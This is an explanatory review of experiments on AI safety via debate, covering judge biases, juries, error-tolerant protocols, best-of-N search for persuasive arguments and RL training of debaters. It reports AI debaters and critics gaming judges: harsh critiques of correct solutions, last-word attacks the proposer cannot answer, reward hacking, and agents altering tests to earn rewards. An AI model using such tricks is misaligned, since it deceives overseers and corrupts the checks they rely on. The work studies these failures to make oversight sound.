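Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested whether the way a debater argues can change people's verdicts when the evidence stays the same. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026, used four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had been most inclined to blame. Each debater spoke three times, first to lay out facts, then to argue, then to rebut, and neither could invent evidence.

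Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, in which one side used one of four styles:

- Anchoring, in which the debater built its later speeches around the facts it had presented at the start.
- Verbosity, in which it used more words and an extra supporting reason to make the same case.
- Jargon, in which it used legal, forensic or technical-sounding terms.
- Fallacies, in which it relied on one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as a straw man or a false choice between two options.

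Liu and colleagues applied each style to either the true or the false accusation and made two versions of each combination, for a total of 68 debates. They had 400 people judge one debate each, then removed those who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast, which left 369. Each speech stayed on screen for a minimum time so that judges couldn't skip ahead.

People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used one of the styles, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side using the style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). No single style had a statistically significant effect.

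| Style | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 |

Each row rests on only 72 to 76 judges, and the estimates are too close together to rank the styles.

The 8.6 points come from preselected arguments. Six AI models judged every debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept an altered debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the style and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest. A debater who only used long words would probably do less well, though training also selects for whatever works.

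The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent couldn't react to the style. When a debater misrepresented its opponent's position, nobody pointed this out. Debate relies on that kind of reply, so the experiment shows that these styles sway people who hear no objection to them. A good opponent might or might not remove much of the effect.

In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a style. Only 72 people judged these debates, so the figure could easily be several points off. If it is accurate, the styles helped only the second speaker.

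These judges were right in about 51% of the ordinary debates and 52% of all debates, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Each style helped the true side as often as the false one, so it had little effect on average accuracy. In training, a style's influence on judges would still reward a model for using it, whichever answer the model defended.

After giving a verdict, judges reported whether they had noticed biased argument. In the altered debates, 30% correctly identified the side using the style, and 48% of these judges had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the others. Recognising the style may have protected them, but people who have already rejected a side may also find it easier to call that side biased. Judges also reported bias in 49% of the unaltered debates. The judges most confident in their verdicts were right less than half the time, and experience of debating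 or of detective stories didn't help.

Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Much of this difference comes from one story about a missing necklace, in which marks left by high heels in a carpet identify the thief. In that story, 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right. Only three judges mentioned physical evidence in the two hardest stories. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies. Courts have tried such checklists with some success, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one.

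### Judges who already have an opinion

The detective stories were new to the judges, but people already have views on many important questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19. They screened 650 people to find 34 judges whose beliefs matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptics. The claims were true or false according to published research, and 121 passed the researchers' checks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, with access to reference sources, and the judge could ask questions. Judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and gave their answer and confidence before and after each one.

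| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

People with mainstream beliefs and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate. Debate ended about 15 points ahead of consultancy for the mainstream group and about 5 points ahead for sceptics, though the second gap was not significant. The gap was larger for the mainstream group because consultancy, in which a lone adviser argues for one answer, made them worse. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% still had the right answer at the end. Sceptics in the same position kept it 60.9% of the time.

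Debate showed no sign of correcting confident mistakes better than consultancy did. Among judges who started out wrong and were at least 70% confident, 33.3% switched to the right answer after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate had a clearer advantage among judges who started out right, more of whom kept their answer after a debate than after a consultancy.

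*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro and colleagues) also balanced its judges by belief. Roughly half started with a false general belief about the topic, which is why the people who read debates began below chance, with 38 of 92 (41.3%) answering correctly. After the debate, 53 did. The improvement is significant (p = .028) but rests on a net gain of 15 judges.

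Carro and colleagues also tested whether correcting one belief changed related ones. Some judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, nearly the same as those who answered about the debated claim. Given the uncertainty across the ten topics, though, guessing could have produced this result.

### People and weaker models on the same debates

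Carro and colleagues showed debates from the same set to eight AI models weaker than the debaters. The table gives accuracy for people and for the models whose before-and-after scores the paper reports when the models were given no instruction about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
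| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The study's title fairly summarizes the averages, but one model, GPT-5.2, did improve. The title also describes improvement rather than final accuracy, on which all five large models ended far ahead of the people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate, while people had much to learn. If so, the experiment doesn't show how the models would judge questions they can't already answer, which is where supervisors most need them.

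The researchers gave the models something to correct by instructing them to hold a true or a false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. With a true belief, it rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, so the debate moved the model further towards its assigned belief in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the instructions told the models both to answer authentically from the assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its view may therefore have been following the first part of the instructions, rather than being stubborn as a person might be.

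Rahman and colleagues had a more favourable result with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant. It was then right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters also knew the profile and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. It is unclear why giving a model a person's beliefs should make it more accurate, and Carro and colleagues found no such advantage.

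### Juries

Adding judges can correct individual mistakes, but it can also make the verdict less accurate. If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 61.3% of the time. With 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each of the 101 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

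In one of the detective stories, 29% of the judges who explained their verdicts were right about a missing briefcase. A majority vote among 11 such judges would be right about 7% of the time, so a jury would have been wrong more often than a single judge.

Judges who make independent errors are also hard to find. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small language models at judging whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of the ten three-judge juries formed from the top five models was right 89.61%. The top judges shared most of their mistakes. Under the formula for discounting several verdicts on one transcript, seven judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as only 1.2 independent judges.

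In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, voting worked better for people than for models. Majority votes by small groups of people rose from 43.1% to 62.5% correct after the debate, and votes weighted by each person's confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not raise individual accuracy above 63.0%. Weighting helped because confident judges were more often right in this study. Those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time but gave only about 28% of the verdicts. In the detective study, where the most confident judges were usually wrong, the same weighting would probably have lowered accuracy.

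Expanding a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no reliable difference. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority tended to give in, and those with the right answer abandoned it more often (25.8%) than those with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models. But those panels also had varied demographic personas, so the mixture of models may not explain the improvement.

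Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, called for solutions to judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by making a correct argument. As Carro and colleagues describe their argument, systematic judge errors can let a dishonest debater win, diverse juries may reduce the risk, and a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias. They also argue that robustness has to hold for the worst claims a debater could steer the debate towards. The experiments with assigned claims measure only the average case.

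### Letting the other debater overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which Irving wrote for the UK AI Security Institute in May 2025, proposes rules that tolerate some of the judge's errors, whereas a jury tries to reduce them. The judge may be wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to defeat it. Bob may rewrite the judge's answers to at most a fraction ε of all questions. If Alice still wins, her argument would have survived any set of errors of that size. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when such an argument exists.

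Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob may rewrite ten answers. In the earlier example of a claim that is true if most of 99 papers support it, Alice has 66 supporting papers. If Bob turns ten of them against her, she still has a majority of 56 and wins. But if her argument is a chain of ten steps that must all hold, Bob can defeat it by rewriting one answer, even if the claim is true and the judge made no mistake. The rule improves safety by rejecting fragile arguments, much as prover-estimator debate does.

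The answer also depends on which questions the fraction refers to. A judge may err on one in 1,000 of the questions people ordinarily face, but trained debaters might steer every debate to the questions it gets wrong. Experimenters can record the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, but they still have to assume that the judge answers most of them correctly.

Bob can't write out a list of every answer he would overrule, so Irving borrows an idea from cross-examination. Before the debate, the experimenters save a copy of Bob. They ask the copy about one question at a time, resetting it after each, and check on a sample of questions that it doesn't overrule too many answers. The debate then uses the copy's choices. The weakness is that the copy must have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving was not sure how to avoid this.

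Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. He also imagined a debate about whether a computer program ever stops. If Bob chooses which answers to overrule after seeing the question, he can reject every answer relevant to that program, because questions about it are a tiny fraction of all the questions one could ask about programs. Irving replied that experimenters could compare ordinary verdicts with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this sets ε for competitiveness rather than safety.

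No change to the debate rules can fix every bias in the judge. In a comment, Irving distinguishes the protocol from the computation it speeds up, in which people would answer every question on every branch of the argument. If people are biased, even that computation can be unsafe. His example is automated safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work.

### Whether a failure carries over to other judges

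Some failures depend little on who is judging. In a debate with an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the false step, so a better judge has no more information to decide with. OpenAI's able judges also failed when debaters were evasive, so there was no reason to expect hurried judges to do better. Failures that come from a judge's habits are harder to predict.

Liu and colleagues used AI judges to select debates, and those debates then moved people in the same direction. This is some evidence that people share the AI judges' weaknesses. But the study had no comparison group of unselected debates, so it doesn't show that arguments that sway AI judges sway people more than other arguments in the same styles would. The researchers had planned to test whether human and AI judges differ but dropped the comparison. They published the models' verdicts, which allow a rough comparison.

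| Story | Who spoke first | People who were right | AI verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | The culprit's accuser | 72% | 51% |
| The Diamond Necklace | The culprit's accuser | 66% | 34% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | The innocent suspect's accuser | 51% | 71% |
| The Missing Briefcase | The innocent suspect's accuser | 29% | 56% |

The human figures cover the 242 people who explained their verdicts, and the AI figures cover six models on 17 debates per story. People did better than the models on the first two stories and worse on the other two. In every story, people sided with the first speaker 20 to 32 points more often than the models did.

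Liu and colleagues report that human judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, which they attribute to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, with the correct debater first in two stories and second in the other two, so the two pairs of stories may differ in difficulty. The gap between people and models is harder to explain by difficulty, since both judged the same debates. A protocol that looked fair with human judges could therefore favour the second speaker when a model judges.

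Judges can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues found that people and GPT-4o without a profile were each right after about 70% of debates but agreed on only 67.9% of the verdicts. If these figures describe the same sessions, both were wrong in about 14% of them, so GPT-4o shared a little under half of the people's errors. If the two had erred independently, GPT-4o would have shared about 30% of the people's errors.

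AI judges also differ from one another. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, when judges erred after debates about logic puzzles, they almost always approved a wrong answer. In the programming pairing with the most errors, the judge rejected a right answer in a third of them. Telling a judge to be more sceptical would help with the logic puzzles but could make the programming errors worse. Which debate rules are worth using can also depend on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers weakened the judge in training, and an extra rebuttal brought its accuracy on test problems nearly back to the stronger judge's accuracy without one.

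Experimenters can check whether a failure carries over by giving the same transcript to another pool of judges. Ten people at $4.50 each cost $45, so a team can afford to show people every debate in which an argument repeatedly beats an AI judge. The opposite check is harder to arrange, because a search that uses only AI judges discards arguments that fool people but not models before any person sees them.

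## Searching for winning arguments without retraining

An experimenter can make an AI debater more persuasive without retraining it. The debater writes many arguments for its side, a second model scores them for persuasiveness, and the debater submits the highest-scoring one. Researchers call this best-of-N, where N is the number of arguments. It is a quick way to attack a protocol, because a debater with many attempts will often produce a misleading argument that it would produce only occasionally in a single attempt.

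### Best-of-N, step by step

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues applied the method in every round of a debate:

1. The debater writes N arguments. When N is larger, the experimenters raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied.
2. A program checks each quotation against the source text and marks the ones that match exactly.
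3. Each argument goes into its own copy of the transcript, next to a placeholder in which the opponent merely insists on being right.
4. A preference model reads the transcript without the source text, as the judge will, and picks a side. The probability it gives to the debater's side is the argument's score.
5. The argument with the highest score enters the debate, and the others are dropped.

Two of the paper's sample arguments are about a narrator's opinion of a man who poses as an alien to get a job. The preference model scored them 99.98% and 95.4%. These scores are high partly because the placeholder contains no counter-argument. The method therefore finds the argument that is most persuasive when unopposed, which may not be the most persuasive after an opponent replies.

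Raising N makes it more likely that a rare but persuasive argument is among the candidates. The table shows this for a kind of argument that the model writes once in 20 attempts. It also gives the expected score of the best candidate, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The last column shows how far selection moves the debater's output from what the model ordinarily writes, using the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula for best-of-N.

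| N | Chance of having the 1-in-20 argument | Best score, in standard deviations above average | Shift in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 56% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 81% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.2 | 5.9 |

The best score rises more slowly as N grows. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4-Turbo became no more persuasive beyond N = 16, although the higher temperature used at N = 32 may have caused this.

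Selecting harder also exploits the scorer's mistakes. Gao and colleagues let a large model play the part of human raters and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. They then selected outputs by the imitator's score and checked them against the large model's. The large model's score first rose and then fell, following

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the shift and α and β depend on the imitator. The score peaks at d = α/2β. They chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. In a debate, the judge corresponds to the imitator and the correct answer to the large model's preference. An experimenter can therefore raise N and look for the point where a debater wins more often but is right less often.

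That point may depend on how much data the judge learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the largest real gain grows roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the scorer, or of the permitted shift in the model's output, whichever is smaller. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. The result held for best-of-N and for another way of shifting a model's output. If developers train a judge to imitate human verdicts, the number of verdicts may similarly limit how hard debaters can usefully optimise against it, though this study had no opposing debater.

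*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows how sensitive such a test can be to the judge's instructions. With N = 16 and 1,920 candidate solutions to programming problems, selection reproduced AI judges' inflated approval without training. When the instructions changed from strict to lenient, Llama and Mistral judges went from rejecting too many solutions to approving far too many of the same solutions. Making judges commit to their own solution first helped those that could solve the problems but hurt the smallest one, which couldn't.

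### Persuasive debaters and hidden stories

Khan and colleagues used the method to produce debaters of different strengths. Their questions were a stricter selection from QuALITY's hard subset, and only the debaters could read the stories. Debaters argued for either the correct answer or the most tempting wrong one over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues alone, the limit was 300 words so that the judge read the same amount.

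To measure persuasiveness, the researchers ran a tournament between 20 debaters. They built these from four models, using different amounts of best-of-N and of a second method, in which a model criticises a draft and the debater revises it. Each debater argued both answers to every question in a match, so an easy assignment could not inflate its win rate. The researchers turned the win rates into Elo ratings, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 points above plain Claude 2.1, which implies it would win about 69% of their debates. The choice of model affected the ratings more than the amount of search did.

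The researchers then had copies of each debater argue against each other on new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. These are the accuracies with best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo:

| Judges | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

In the human test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The 89% comes from earlier readers of QuALITY's hard questions, and the researchers expected people to do at least as well on their stricter selection. Letting judges question the debaters did not change human accuracy. The AI judge scored low in consultancy partly because it readily believed a lone adviser.

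Greater persuasiveness helped judges because debaters gained more from it when they defended the correct answer. Quotations probably explain this. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations and longer ones. AI judges were most accurate when debaters could submit only quotations, less accurate when they also read arguments, and least accurate when they read only arguments. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly. Best-of-N can fix that mistake by finding a better passage, but it helps the dishonest debater less because fewer genuine passages support the wrong answer. In consultancy, no opponent quotes the passage that would expose a dishonest adviser, and more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate.

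The researchers noted that the result may not hold without checked quotations, because a dishonest debater could then invent a different story. They also found that debate gave no benefit when GPT-4 argued before a Claude 2 judge on questions with no hidden text. Their debaters tended to concede when assigned the wrong answer, even when told not to. Some of the honest side's advantage may therefore come from the models' training to be honest, and the researchers did not know whether debate would work with deceptive models.

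A debater's persuasiveness also depends on who is judging. Accuracy was lower when GPT-4-Base scored the arguments and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates than when GPT-4-Turbo did both. AI judges rated Claude 2.1 (best-of-4) 139 points above GPT-3.5 (best-of-16), but human judges were about equally accurate with either. Finding arguments that fool people therefore requires a scorer that predicts human verdicts.

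### Searching through both sides' replies

In 2026, a team at Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to test protocols before training. The team scored arguments against actual replies, whereas Khan's method used a placeholder. The team also measured the accuracy of the selected proposer's answers instead of the judge's accuracy. In training, a judge can improve the proposer as long as its verdicts favour correct answers on average, even if its own accuracy doesn't rise.

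The main debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B. For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions, the critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution, and the proposer wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge estimated the probability that a solution was correct. The procedure favoured the critiques that lowered this probability most, then the solutions that did best against those critiques.

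The team could then calculate the effect of different amounts of search from the same pool. If r is a solution's rank from the bottom among 50, best-of-n selects it with probability

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The top solution has a 2% chance of selection when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. Higher n makes the estimates noisier, because they depend on fewer solutions.

The study used 28 questions from three sets, chosen because Sonnet solved them in some attempts but not most. LiveCodeBench contains competition programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 contains grid puzzles, and miniF2F contains problems that require proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check the proofs.

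| Task | More search by the proposer, with only a judge | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Wins rose and accuracy fell | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose further |
| Puzzles | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose further |
| Proofs | Signs of judge hacking | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell and wins rose |

The extra rounds might have helped only because they added more text, so the team let a proposer working alone use as much text for thinking as the longest debate had used. Debate was still better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking was better on proofs. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and with questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got right.

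Also selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference on average. In programming, it helped on five of the ten questions, where better critiques could find an input that made the solution fail. On another question, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and selecting for persuasiveness made the proposer less accurate. A follow-up comment on the study found that the extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged over them. Picking the critique that hurt the proposer most added little, except in programming with a rebuttal.

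One of the team's examples shows that a persuasive critique can be wrong. The problem is to find how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a figure with several arms. The proposer guessed a formula that matched the sample answer but was wrong in general. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also arrived at 6 and found no error there, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique put the correct value at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The team counts this as a successful counterexample, but the correct value is 5: one step to the first end and an average of four more to the other. The judge rejected a wrong solution because of a wrong calculation, and might have rejected a correct solution the same way.

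The null result for critics is weak evidence that training a critic is unnecessary, because the questions may have been too easy or the proposer may not have searched hard enough for arguments that exploit an ordinary critic. The team also turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money. Critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, which could make the judge distrust them.

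### What search misses, and what it costs

Best-of-N can choose only among arguments that the model writes, so a trick that appears once in 1,000 attempts will appear in only about 1.6% of best-of-16 searches. If the model was trained to be honest, selection can discard its concessions but can't produce a lie that it never tells.

Selecting one round at a time also misses plans that only succeed in later rounds. A claim that looks dull in the first round may set up a change of meaning in the third, but a scorer that sees only the first round will discard it. Arcadia's method looks ahead, but it took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and $500 per question, plus about $3 for the judge. At the same price per call, adding 20 replies to every rebuttal would take a million more calls and cost about $9,500 per question. Such a search would be far too expensive for finding an obfuscated argument that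 unfolds over ten rounds.

Khan's method takes less compute because the amount it needs grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. To get enough arguments of the right length, the team generated three drafts for each one it needed, so a three-round debate with best-of-16 took 288 drafts. Both kinds of search work on models that can't be retrained, and an experimenter can change a rule and search again without choosing new training settings. But the search has to be repeated for every new question.

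Training spreads its computation over many questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, for example, trained debaters on the same kind of hidden-text questions that Khan's team used. A trained debater can discover a trick on one question and use it on all the others, whereas best-of-N starts again each time. Arcadia Alignment's team says its method can't study such universal judge hacking.

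Gao and colleagues found some reason to expect best-of-N and reinforcement learning to agree. When they compared the imitator's score with the large model's, the two methods followed similar curves, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. But they studied one model optimising against a fixed scorer, and in debate the opponent changes too.

Arcadia Alignment's team regards success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. The claim that it is necessary is doubtful. A critic that can't find a counterexample in 50 attempts might learn to find one in training, so a protocol could fail the best-of-N test and still work once both sides have been trained on it.

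## Training models to win

Experimenters have to train a model on the judge's verdicts to find out what it would learn to write. Developers would use debate the same way, and this training is also the hardest test of a protocol, because reinforcement learning (RL) makes any trick that wins more common at every step.

A simplified model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each training step multiplies an argument's probability by exp(ηr), where r is the reward and η sets the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. One trick always wins (r = 1), and all the model's other arguments win half the time (r = 0.5). With η = 0.5, the odds of the model using the trick grow by about 28% a step. If it starts by using the trick in one debate in 1,000, it will use it in half of them after 28 steps. Starting from one in a million, it takes 56 steps. Debate depends on the opponent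 learning to answer the trick, which can slow or reverse this growth.

Developers would normally keep the judge fixed while the debaters train, and the judge would usually be an AI model. Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight Team explains why in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. No program can check whether code is easy to maintain, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to read in time. But in every set-up the team tried, a model that trained alone on an AI judge's verdicts learned to fool the judge. The team suspects that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it. Its main worry is that the habit will spread, so that a coding agent that earns rewards by altering its tests may come to act more generally as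 if the end justified the means.

### Two early attempts

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes Ansh Radhakrishnan's results from trying RL with versions of Claude 2. Two copies of the model argued for different answers to a question about a QuALITY story that the judge could not read. Each wrote a single speech without seeing the other's, because debaters in earlier trials at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. The reward was the logarithm of the odds that the judge gave to a debater's answer. If the judge was 80% sure of one answer, the debater defending it received a reward of log 4, or about 1.39, and the other debater lost the same amount.

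The judge trained alongside the debaters on questions with known answers. In 50 training steps, its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Later versions of the debaters beat earlier ones, but stronger debaters did not make a given judge clearly more accurate, so most of the gain seems to have come from training the judge. Radhakrishnan thought the models of the time were probably too weak for stronger debaters to show a clear benefit. A judge that keeps training may also learn to handle debaters' new tricks, but only where someone can supply the right answers.

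In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters while keeping the judge fixed. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had first trained on human verdicts, partly because the original agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. At each turn the debater wrote two alternative speeches, the debate continued from both, and the judge's final confidence showed which speech had worked better. Training then shifted the model towards the better speech using direct preference optimisation, a simpler substitute for RL. With two turns per debate, this gave three pairs of speeches for each side of a question, so 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training.

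The fully trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. When equally trained copies debated each other on 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than with the starting version. A lone adviser trained the same way also became more convincing. The judge agreed with it 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

Training led the debaters to quote almost twice as many words from the story. The advisers quoted less, and 98% of the quoted text in their second speeches was repeated from their first. Arnesen and colleagues then replaced the judge with GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debater versions' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the advisers. The advisers had apparently learned what appealed to one judge, which is an early sign of judge hacking, while the debaters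 had learned something more general.

Rebuttal contributed little. Across all versions of the model, judges were right in 77% of debates and 75% of double consultancies, where neither side responds to the other. One-turn debates did as well as two-turn debates. Both early studies also assigned each debater an answer, so their results show whether trained debaters help a judge choose, but not whether a model trained by debate gives better answers itself. The 2026 studies let the model choose its own answer.

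### A critic that learned to condemn correct answers

In July 2026, Wells, Velja and colleagues reported experiments with a protocol they call propose-critique-decide. A proposer solves a problem, a critic argues against the solution, and a judge decides whether the solution is valid. In the longer version, the proposer replies to the critique and the critic speaks last. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, learned both the proposer and critic roles. Llama 3.1 8B was the weaker judge, and the Qwen model served as judge in separate runs. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems.

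The researchers added two baselines. They expected a proposer judged without a critic to do worst, and a proposer rewarded for matching the true answer to do best. Their measure of success was the proposer's accuracy on new problems. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

Accuracy rose under all four methods. With Llama as the judge, both versions of debate finished between the two baselines, as the researchers had hoped. With Qwen as the judge, the methods were hard to tell apart, because Qwen could classify the solutions almost perfectly before training.

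The judge's verdicts got worse in the longer version. With Llama as judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because Llama rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge changed in the same way, but more slowly. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by insisting that a sound solution fell far short of a proof. In the longer version, the critic sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and condemned the solution in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

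The proposer kept improving under such a judge because training compares the eight attempts at a problem with one another. Suppose four of the eight are right, and the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution then scores 0.075 above the average and a wrong one 0.075 below, so the proposer still learns to be right. A judge that accepted 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones would produce differences of 0.4, more than five times as large. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject right and wrong solutions equally often, the proposer would learn nothing.

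This protocol was therefore failing on judge accuracy but working on answer quality. Wells and colleagues noted that a developer who wants only good proposals might accept a dishonest critic. They still thought the critic's behaviour might be their most important finding, and they traced it to two flaws in the rules. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong and gets no reward for honesty, and it also has the last word. They proposed simultaneous closing statements and a large penalty for a critic whose attack the proposer can show to be baseless. They did not know whether such repairs would together make the protocol robust or whether each would only uncover a subtler failure.

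The comparison with the baselines is weak evidence. The published curves come from one random seed, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the order of the curves. The researchers also worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the lone proposer, and they told the debaters to seek the truth without testing the effect of this instruction. They did not compare debate with a setup in which the critic stays fixed while the proposer trains. The evidence for the critic's behaviour is stronger, because it appeared with both judges and is clear in the transcripts.

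### A stable judge and a critic on a word limit

The Google DeepMind experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published the next month, used a similar game. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means earning that reward through the judge's errors. The trained model was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The judge could solve about 66% of them, and the trained model started slightly below that rate but soon passed it.

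In the main version, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic replied in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, and the judge voted eight times. Each earned its share of the votes, so if six favoured the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team compared this with a proposer facing the same judge without a critic, and with a proposer rewarded for giving the correct answer.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
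|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Judge, after a debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Judge, proposer alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the lone proposer and the proposer trained on true answers, a gain of only 2 points. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warned that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

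Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak accuracy. The lone proposer's accuracy fell as training went on, while accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training then. The table therefore makes the lone proposer look better than it would be in practice.

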